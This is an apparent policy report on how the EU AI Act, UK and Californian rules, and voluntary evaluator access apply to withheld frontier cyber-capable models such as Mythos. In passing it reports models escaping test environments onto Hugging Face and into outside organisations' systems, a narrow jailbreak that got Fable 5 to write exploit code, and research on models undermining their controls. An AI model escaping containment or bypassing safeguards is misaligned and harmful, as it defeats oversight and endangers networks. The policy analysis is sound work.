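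Under the Commission's FAQ, a withheld model also counts as on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write much of the code for a chatbot that it sells in France. The developer could argue that its engineers could have written the code themselves, so the model was helpful but not essential. This argument gets weaker as AI takes over more of the development work.

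*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would cover internal deployment, then tests them against the objections. Weil answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act covers a model used only internally, subject to the two conditions about essential services and people's rights. But Weil is answering for general-purpose models as a whole, while the argument about "always" concerns only the most powerful ones.

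The other objection is that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market or in service (text reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA). Lawyers raised this objection in October to the idea that the Commission could act over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, since both happened during tests.

The exclusion has two limits that could matter in those cases. First, it ends once the model is on the market, so it can't cover tests of a model that the company already sells in Europe. OpenAI was testing several models when they reached Hugging Face, and the exclusion may cover some but not others. Second, Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" inside the Act. But the Act's definition describes a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, which doesn't fit well with a model accidentally escaping onto the open internet.

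The sceptics have the better argument when a model never leaves the company and nobody in the EU uses it. The binding articles impose the duties on providers, a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and a sentence in a recital is a weak basis for a large fine. The case for applying the Act is much stronger if staff in the EU use the model or if the company needs it to run a product it sells there. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on its guidelines, which don't bind the Court.

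### The duties that follow

Once the Act applies, most of the duties relevant to cyberattacks depend on whether the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach this total in less than twelve days, so a frontier model in 2026 almost certainly exceeds it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its answers to common questions about AI agents list autonomy and tool use among the factors that can decide a designation.

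A model over the threshold needs no designation, so Schaefer's criticism in May that the Commission had designated no models is less damaging than it sounds.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan computing well ahead, so the deadline can fall months before launch. A developer can argue in the notification that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold.

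It is less clear whether a developer has to notify the Commission about a model it doesn't intend to offer in the EU. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* mentions notification by providers who know they are "developing" such a model, while the FAQ also refers to models going to the EU market. Anthropic would have had trouble using this ambiguity to avoid notifying, because it sold its earlier models in Europe and released a Mythos-class model to the public in June.

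All providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing the model on the EU market. None of these duties requires a provider to publish anything about software flaws the model has found.

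**Systemic-risk duties.** Article 55 adds four more. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse.

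The duty to assess risk matters most for a model like Mythos. The provider has to consider what the model could do to European networks even if only a handful of people in Europe can use it. It also has to protect the model, so an intrusion like the one on 7 April would be relevant to whether the provider was complying. But a provider can meet all four duties without telling any European company about the flaws the model has found in that company's products.

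### The Code of Practice

Most developers show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. A company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The safety and security chapter turns Article 55 into a procedure. Signatories set out in a framework which risks they look for and what level of risk they will accept. Cyber offence is one of the risks they must always consider. They test each model against the framework, choose safeguards, secure the model's weights, and send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market. They also commit to deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

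Restricting a model is one of the Code's suggestions for reducing risk. GGI, an alliance of law and accounting firms, notes that staged access, vetted users and monitoring for misuse are the sort of measures the guidance recommends, and that Anthropic appeared to be taking such measures with Mythos. A European authority would therefore struggle to argue that withholding the model was itself a breach.

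In April the Commission relied on the Code because it had no firmer basis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said signatories must assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". This gave the Commission a reason to ask Anthropic about Mythos before anyone in the EU was known to have it, but no right to an answer, because the report to the AI Office is due only when a developer is about to enter the EU market.

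The Code also lets companies decide much of what they disclose. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that it names the steps at which a developer must disclose something, but the developer decides what is relevant. She gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which refused some of the dangerous tasks in OpenAI's ability tests. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This is cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look safer. An official comparing two cyber evaluations should ask how each company counted refusals before reading the scores.

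### What the AI Office can demand

| Article | What the Commission can ask for | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Access to the model, including source code | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | Compliance, risk reduction, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
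| 101 | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent |

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if those talks fail. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a formal request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline. The company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for anything false or missing. National authorities responsible for the AI Act can ask the AI Office to request documents they need for their supervisory work, which may be more realistic than writing to a developer in San Francisco themselves.

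*Article 92* in the European Commission's text gives the AI Office a right to access models for evaluation. The office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Commission could reasonably read this as covering a version without filters, since testing the filtered product may reveal little about the underlying model. A developer might dispute that reading, or ask to host the tests itself. The article doesn't specify what kind of secure access is enough.

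If the evaluation produces a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. *Article 93* in the European Commission's text also allows the Commission to accept a promise from the provider and make it binding. In a dispute over a restricted model, a company might promise regular briefings or a testing schedule in return for an end to the case. All the measures in the article reduce risk or bring the provider into compliance, and several limit supply. Under the article, the Commission can order Anthropic to withdraw Mythos from the EU but not to supply it to a German bank.

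Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text, a company that withholds documents or blocks an evaluation risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches a main duty, such as by ignoring a systemic risk. The maximum is 3 percent of turnover once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

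Developers worry about leaks when they hand over details of a dangerous model. Under Article 78, the Commission, the national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer therefore can't refuse a request just because the material is confidential. But it can fairly ask how the AI Office will store details of an unpatched flaw or a working exploit, and whether the office needs them.

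CEPS argued in June that the legal text already mostly covers such models, but that the means of applying it are lacking. It wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate offensive cyber abilities without relying on developers' claims. This matters most for Article 92, since the office could make little use of a right to test a model without staff who can build exploits.

### Mythos at three dates

| | 7 April: no known EU recipient | After the 2 June expansion | After 2 August |
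|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model on the EU market? | Contested, probably not | Very probably | Yes, assuming Fable 5 was on sale there |
| Do the systemic-risk duties apply? | Contested | Very probably | Yes |
| Can the AI Office compel answers or testing? | No (settled) | No (settled) | Yes (settled) |
| Does the Act entitle a European organisation to use the model? | No (settled) | No (settled) | No (settled) |

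On 7 April, no EU organisation was known to have Mythos Preview. The Commission could argue that the launch partners' European engineers were using it, that Anthropic needed it for products on sale in Europe, or that Recital 97 covers such models in every case. The first argument is the strongest legally, but it depends on facts only Anthropic and its partners had. Even if the Commission had been right, it could not have compelled an answer, because its powers began four months later. It could ask questions under the Code and hope for cooperation, which is roughly what happened.

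**After 2 June.** According to Bloomberg, the new members were to include ENISA. Supplying the model to an EU agency for use on real systems looks like placing it on the market, even if the agency pays nothing. Anthropic could argue that helping a public body isn't a commercial activity, but that would be hard to defend because Glasswing became a paid service once the free credits ran out. The exact date of placement depends on when ENISA or another EU member first received the model, which can't be determined from the press announcement.

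From that day Anthropic would have owed the full set of duties. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, but Mythos Preview was too recent to qualify for this extension.

A week later Anthropic made the question much easier to answer by releasing Fable 5 to the public. The Commission's guidelines treat anything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so if Fable 5 was on sale in the EU, as Anthropic's public models normally are, Mythos 5 was on the market there too, even if no European had used it with the filters off.

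From 2 August, the AI Office could require documents about Mythos 5 and, if these were insufficient, test the model. It could also ask about failures from before August. It is uncertain whether the Office can fine a company for a failure that began and ended in the spring, when the duties already applied but fines had not yet been introduced. A failure that continued into August, such as still not having written the documentation, is much easier to punish.

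The dispute about withheld models no longer matters much for Mythos. It will matter again when a developer finishes a new model, announces that it is too dangerous to release and gives it only to partners outside Europe. The developer would have a small incentive to leave Europeans out, because supplying even one of them triggers the legal duties. It is small for Anthropic and OpenAI because they have to meet the same duties for their public models anyway.

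### The first requests

The AI Office used its powers three weeks after receiving them. On 24 August it sent general-purpose model providers a letter titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, concludes that the AI Office expected companies by August to have worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, written their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

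The word "simple" could mislead a company that knows EU competition law, where it can leave a simple request unanswered without a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such exception.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

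On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent such requests to OpenAI, about the Hugging Face breach, and to Anthropic, about a model that had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Virkkunen had not named either company in public. It is unclear from the published accounts whether these requests were additional letters or part of the August round.

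By early December both companies had replied. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. The sources also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

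This would directly test the argument over internal models. If the Commission opens proceedings on that basis, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably rely on the research exclusion, and a fine would probably reach the Court of Justice. If the Commission limits the case to models already on sale in Europe, it has a better chance of winning but leaves the status of internal models unresolved. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, and nobody has reported a request for evaluation access under Article 92.

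These powers may also be too slow to rely on in an emergency. The AI Office was still reading replies more than three months after sending its first letters. AISI estimated that open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to catch up, so if the next withheld model raises urgent questions, the formal procedure could finish after the restriction has stopped mattering.

### The United Kingdom and California

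AISI has no statutory power to test a model, so a developer can legally refuse. The voluntary arrangement worked well for Mythos Preview.

The drawback became clear later in the year when Anthropic, as Martino Lena notes, released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Both decisions may have had good reasons, but AISI had no legal way to insist on testing the model, and Britain's access to the next one depends on whether Anthropic finds the arrangement worthwhile. The AI Office could send an Article 92 request in the same position, although it would get an answer much more slowly.

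California has dealt with internal use more directly than the EU. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By default, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

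The Californian duty applies even if a company keeps a model in-house, so it doesn't matter whether the model is on the market. The penalties are much lower than the EU's, at up to $1 million per violation, and the state gets only a summary of assessments that the company chose to make. Foreign authorities get nothing under the law, since the reports go to an office in California. EU legislators could take the same approach by moving the sentence about systemic-risk models from Recital 97 into a binding article and stating which duties apply before a model reaches the market.

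## Deciding what to give an authority abroad and how to protect the model

Most authorities outside the United States have no legal power over an American AI developer. A central bank in Canada or a cybersecurity agency in Japan can only ask for information about a withheld model. The developer has to decide how much to offer beyond what the law requires. It can offer anything from a phone call before launch to a desk in its office for the authority's staff. The right choice depends mainly on what the authority needs to find out.

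### Accountability without legal power

A developer is accountable to a body if it has to explain its conduct to that body, and the body can question the explanation and impose consequences when the answers are unsatisfactory. Access to a model supplies evidence for this process but doesn't replace it. An institute may test a model thoroughly, find a serious problem and still have no way to delay the release.

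When cooperation is voluntary, a developer decides how much to explain to a foreign authority and can ignore its questions. The consequences of refusing are weak and mostly indirect. The authority can announce that the developer refused to answer, advise government departments to buy from someone else, warn banks against relying on the product or ask for a new law. These steps matter more to a developer with many customers in the country than to one with none. The AI Office has been in a much stronger position since August, when the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act took effect.

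Independent evaluators don't fill this gap. METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, said some years ago in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its reports can give a foreign authority much better evidence, but the authority still needs some power of its own to act on it.

### Why a developer might owe more

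The simplest reason to give authorities abroad warnings or access to a model is that people in their countries also bear the risk. A model that can take over weakly defended company networks endangers companies in Portugal and Kenya as well as Texas, whether or not the developer sells anything there. This supports warning almost every government, because a warning lets people protect themselves. It is a weaker argument for handing over the model, since most governments could do little with it.

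Selling in a country creates a narrower but stronger obligation. A developer that earns money from German customers should be ready to answer German officials' questions about what those customers are using. This argument is weak while nobody in the country can buy the model. It applied much more clearly to Mythos once Anthropic put Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos, on general sale.

Some authorities also have to keep a power grid or a payment system running. An agency that can order urgent repairs will prevent more harm with an early briefing than a ministry that cannot act on it. This is a reason to favour particular agencies over governments in general, and to give them information before anything else.

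Developers also have a selfish reason to cooperate, because leaving reasonable questions unanswered strengthens the case for tighter regulation. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

Sharing access also carries a serious risk, because every recipient gives thieves another way in, and even specialists get attacked. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small ministry with less experience might not do as well.

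Many governments could make the same claim. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside tests. If 21 countries each ran a test of that length, one after another, the last would finish after 420 working days, or about 20 months. That is longer than the roughly seven months open-weight models took to catch up with Mythos Preview.

Joint testing would solve much of this problem. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and the EU could send one team on behalf of 27 countries. Authorities could also share an evaluator's results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and much non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report that included non-public details only if the companies had approved them. A developer could let foreign authorities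 read its private report under a secrecy agreement.

The hardest objection to giving authorities abroad access to the model is that some governments would use it to attack others. Defensive and offensive cyber work are often closely linked. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Withholding the model but sharing a list of the unpatched flaws it found wouldn't remove the danger, because the list would help an attacker who has never used the model.

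These objections are weak against advance notice, since a launch date and a general description are of little use to a thief or a hostile agency. They are much stronger against sharing an unfiltered model or details of flaws. A developer can reasonably notify every authority that has networks to defend, and give more to those that can explain how they would use and protect what they receive.

### The options

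The table lists the options roughly in order of how much of the model or the company each exposes. A developer can combine options, for instance by allowing tests with reduced safeguards only on its own premises.

| Option | What the authority can verify | What could leak | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Nothing yet, but it can prepare | The launch date and the kinds of systems at risk | Embargo, named contacts |
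| Confidential briefing | Whether the developer's account is consistent | Unpatched flaws, if the developer names them | Secrecy agreement, small audience, no exploit details |
| Documents | Which tests the developer ran and how it reasoned | Training methods and weaknesses in safeguards | Encrypted transfer or a reading room, access logs |
| Supervised testing on the developer's premises | How the model performs on the authority's own tasks | Exploits the model writes, and the authority's test tasks | Company machines, screened and escorted visitors |
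| Remote testing | How the filtered product behaves | Login details and the model's answers | Expiring accounts, activity logs, weights kept on the developer's servers |
| Testing with safeguards reduced | What the model can do without filters | Working exploits and ways around the filters | Isolated machines, minimal permissions, strict rules on storing results |
| Resident staff | How the company trains, uses and monitors its models | Almost anything an employee can see | Screening, company equipment, cooling-off periods, redaction |

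### Notice, briefings and documents

Advance notice is useful only if it arrives early enough to act on. Two weeks would let an agency reschedule maintenance and put more staff on patching.

In a briefing, officials can ask questions and notice contradictions, but they can't check the answers. The developer usually shouldn't name specific software flaws, because the details belong with whoever can fix them. A national agency can't patch Windows, so it needs to know only that an urgent Windows patch is coming. The exception is a flaw that people have to work around before a patch exists.

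An authority can learn more from documents, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. For a review in October 2025, METR drew on internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a review of the February 2026 report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An authority could do the same without access to a model. It would learn whether the developer had done the work and reasoned sensibly, but it would still depend on the developer's measurements.

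An authority with limited time should first ask for internal test results both with and without safeguards. A company that reports only the results with safeguards can make its model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

Officials may still not know which decisions to ask about. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where a company must make a judgement that science can't settle. For each point, the company would state what it decided and on what principle. The AI Office wouldn't prescribe the answer, but it could compare companies and question the ones that made unusual choices. Lena wants the proposal included in the next revision of the Code of Practice.

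One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI relied mainly on the model being well behaved. Testing Astra for hacking ability would not reveal that decision, although it affects how much an authority should trust the company's monitoring.

The proposal would take little effort to carry out and reveals nothing that would help a thief steal the model. However, companies could respond with standard phrases, and a well-explained decision can still be a bad one. An authority with no legal powers could immediately use such a list as a questionnaire.

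### Testing the model

Testing gives an authority evidence that the developer didn't write. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

- Black-box access: testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. They may also get a version without safety training, or permission to switch filters off.
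- Grey-box access: testers see some of the model's workings, such as the probability of each word it might produce next, and can train it further on their own data.
- White-box access: testers can read and change the calculations inside the model.

Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Further training can bring out skills that ordinary requests don't reveal, and the model's output probabilities let testers estimate more precisely from fewer attempts. But testers can also use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design, which the developer may regard as trade secrets.

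Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine depth of access, information and time. The lowest level, for minor updates and low-risk models, includes black-box access to versions with safeguards removed and at least 20 working days of testing. The middle level adds some grey-box access and is meant for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. The top level adds white-box access, which no outside evaluator had tried on a closed model by January 2026.

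Three days with a filtered model would therefore fall below Charnock and colleagues' minimum, while Mythos Preview would have warranted the middle level because of its large lead at building exploits. The levels are only a proposal, based on what companies had disclosed publicly. They are still useful to an official drafting a request, because the Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word.

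Supervised testing suits an authority that has good tests but weak security. Its staff run their tasks on the developer's machines, and the results stay on site. The authority also takes a risk, because the developer may see the tasks and train a later model on them. Some test material, such as a simulated copy of a national power grid, is also sensitive in itself. Secure enclaves (sealed computing environments) could eventually let each side hide its material from the other, but in January they still required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

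Remote testing is more convenient because testers work from their own office. The tester's account is the main weak point, since anyone who steals the login gets the same access as the tester. Accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to the task reduce the damage a stolen login can do.

Testers often ask for reduced safeguards because filters can hide what a model is able to do. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. Good access improves the evidence but doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR's estimate of how long a software task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR chose to treat the test runs.

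A model without filters is also the most dangerous kind to expose if a password is stolen. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious tester could use it to carry out a cyberattack, and that records of successful tricks could help others get past the public version's filters. They recommend separating duties so that nobody has more access than their job requires. They think companies can manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts. This is plausible for a few experienced institutes, but less so for dozens of agencies that have never handled such a model.

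### Staff inside the company

Tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and outside evaluators can examine those procedures only if they work inside the company.

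Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it began giving METR "employee-like access" in October. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

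That power mattered in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and explain which findings depended on that evidence.

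A foreign authority can learn METR's conclusions from the public report but can't check most of the reasoning. It could ask Anthropic for the full version under a confidentiality agreement, since Anthropic removed the material to keep it from competitors and a testing institute is not a competitor.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessments are narrower than METR's role at Anthropic:

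- A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will work on site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
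- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo Research accepted. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

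The rule on conversations gives OpenAI a good deal of control, because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. The right to disclose a refusal partly remedies this, since readers will at least know that something is missing, even if they can't tell how serious it is.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. The assessors will have access to some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, but only what each assessment needs.

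Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has as an evaluator, as Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison is misleading on this most important point because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

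Gyges is right that testing by outsiders a company invites isn't accountability, but it is still useful. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A foreign authority should treat such work as good evidence, while bearing in mind that the tester had access only by the company's invitation.

Hungary has proposed something closer to bank supervision. In October it published an informal discussion paper suggesting a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, the team would take part while companies were still developing and testing models, and could slow or stop work on any it considered too risky. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said in December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

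FAST would be able to impose consequences, which METR and OpenAI's assessors can't. But the EU can't simply send officials into an office in San Francisco, so it would probably have to make admitting them a condition of selling in Europe. That would need new legislation, because Article 92 provides for testing a model, not for stationing officials permanently at the company.

Staffing is another obstacle. The AI Office has over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30, nearly three quarters of the safety unit. A more realistic start would be to place one or two EU experts alongside the evaluators already working inside each developer, with the AI Office keeping any power to order a halt.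 The experts could then report a problem without also having to decide how to punish colleagues they see every day.

### Three authorities and one model

Suppose a developer has a model that can break into widely used banking software and plans to supply it to 50 organisations in a month. Another country's financial supervisor, cybersecurity agency and testing institute ask for access.

The supervisor wants to know whether its banks can keep payments running. It can't repair their software, and few supervisors could test a frontier model, so a confidential briefing is enough if it covers the kinds of systems at risk, the vendors working on patches and when the patches are likely to be ready. The supervisor can then tell banks to have engineers ready and to allow emergency changes outside normal maintenance hours. If the briefing leaked, it would cause alarm but give attackers little useful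 information. A bank that wants to run the model on its own code should apply separately for defensive access.

The cybersecurity agency has to protect systems while some patches are still unfinished. It needs the briefing plus documents on the few flaws that affect the systems it protects, listing the vulnerable versions, temporary workarounds and signs of an attack. It doesn't need a working exploit. If it also wants to check government software, a tool that returns only findings and patches is enough. If the agency belongs to an intelligence service, the developer can withhold the technical description and send only the workaround, although a skilled team might infer the flaw from it.

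Only the testing institute needs the model itself, because it has to judge whether the developer's claims are true. It should get 20 working days of remote access to the filtered and unfiltered versions and the raw reasoning, along with the developer's own results. A month has only about 21 working days, so the developer would have to open the accounts almost at once or delay the release. If the institute can't secure its own machines, it can run the same tests on the developer's premises.

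The institute could share a short summary of its findings with the supervisor and the agency. Neither would then have a reason to request its own test, so the institute would be the only one of the three authorities with a login that an attacker could steal.

### Signs that an arrangement is failing

The most common sign is too little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, testers can find obvious problems but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. If a model succeeds at a dangerous attack in 5 percent of attempts, testers who make ten attempts have a 60 percent chance of seeing no success. With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 percent. A report that testers found no evidence of danger therefore means very little unless it also gives the number of attempts.

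Other signs are easy to check:

- The developer changed the model after the test. Twenty days before a release, the company may still be training it, so testers should ask for a short retest of the final version.
- The testers had no version without filters and couldn't see the model's reasoning.
- The developer approves the wording. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed this at the top, which helps, but a reader can't know what an earlier draft contained.
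- The report doesn't mention redactions, and the testers have no right to disclose them.
- Nobody at the authority can use what it receives. A hundred pages of test results are of little value to an agency without someone who can spot a badly designed test.
- The developer ends or narrows the access soon after an unfavourable report.

An authority can protect itself against most of these problems by asking for a short written agreement before testing starts. The agreement would set out the model version, the number of days, the safeguards the developer will switch off and the authority's right to disclose any limits on the work. If the developer refuses a term, the authority can still go ahead, but it should publish the refusal next to the results.

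## When the developer's own government controls access

A developer can offer a foreign authority briefings, tests or a desk in its office only while its own government allows it. In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. By then OpenAI had also limited the launch of a new model at the US government's request.

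### The June shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and the less filtered Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

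Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

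Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company had to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model, and Lutnick counted use by a foreign national inside the United States as an export. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including any who might have helped to fix the safeguards.

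CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

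The company and the government then held daily talks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the behaviour Amazon had reported. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the new terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and the terms for Fable 5 stayed the same. Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, to American organisations.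 The French government still could not use it, although a French engineer at a listed American company could.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four commitments to the US government:

- It will give designated officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
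- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

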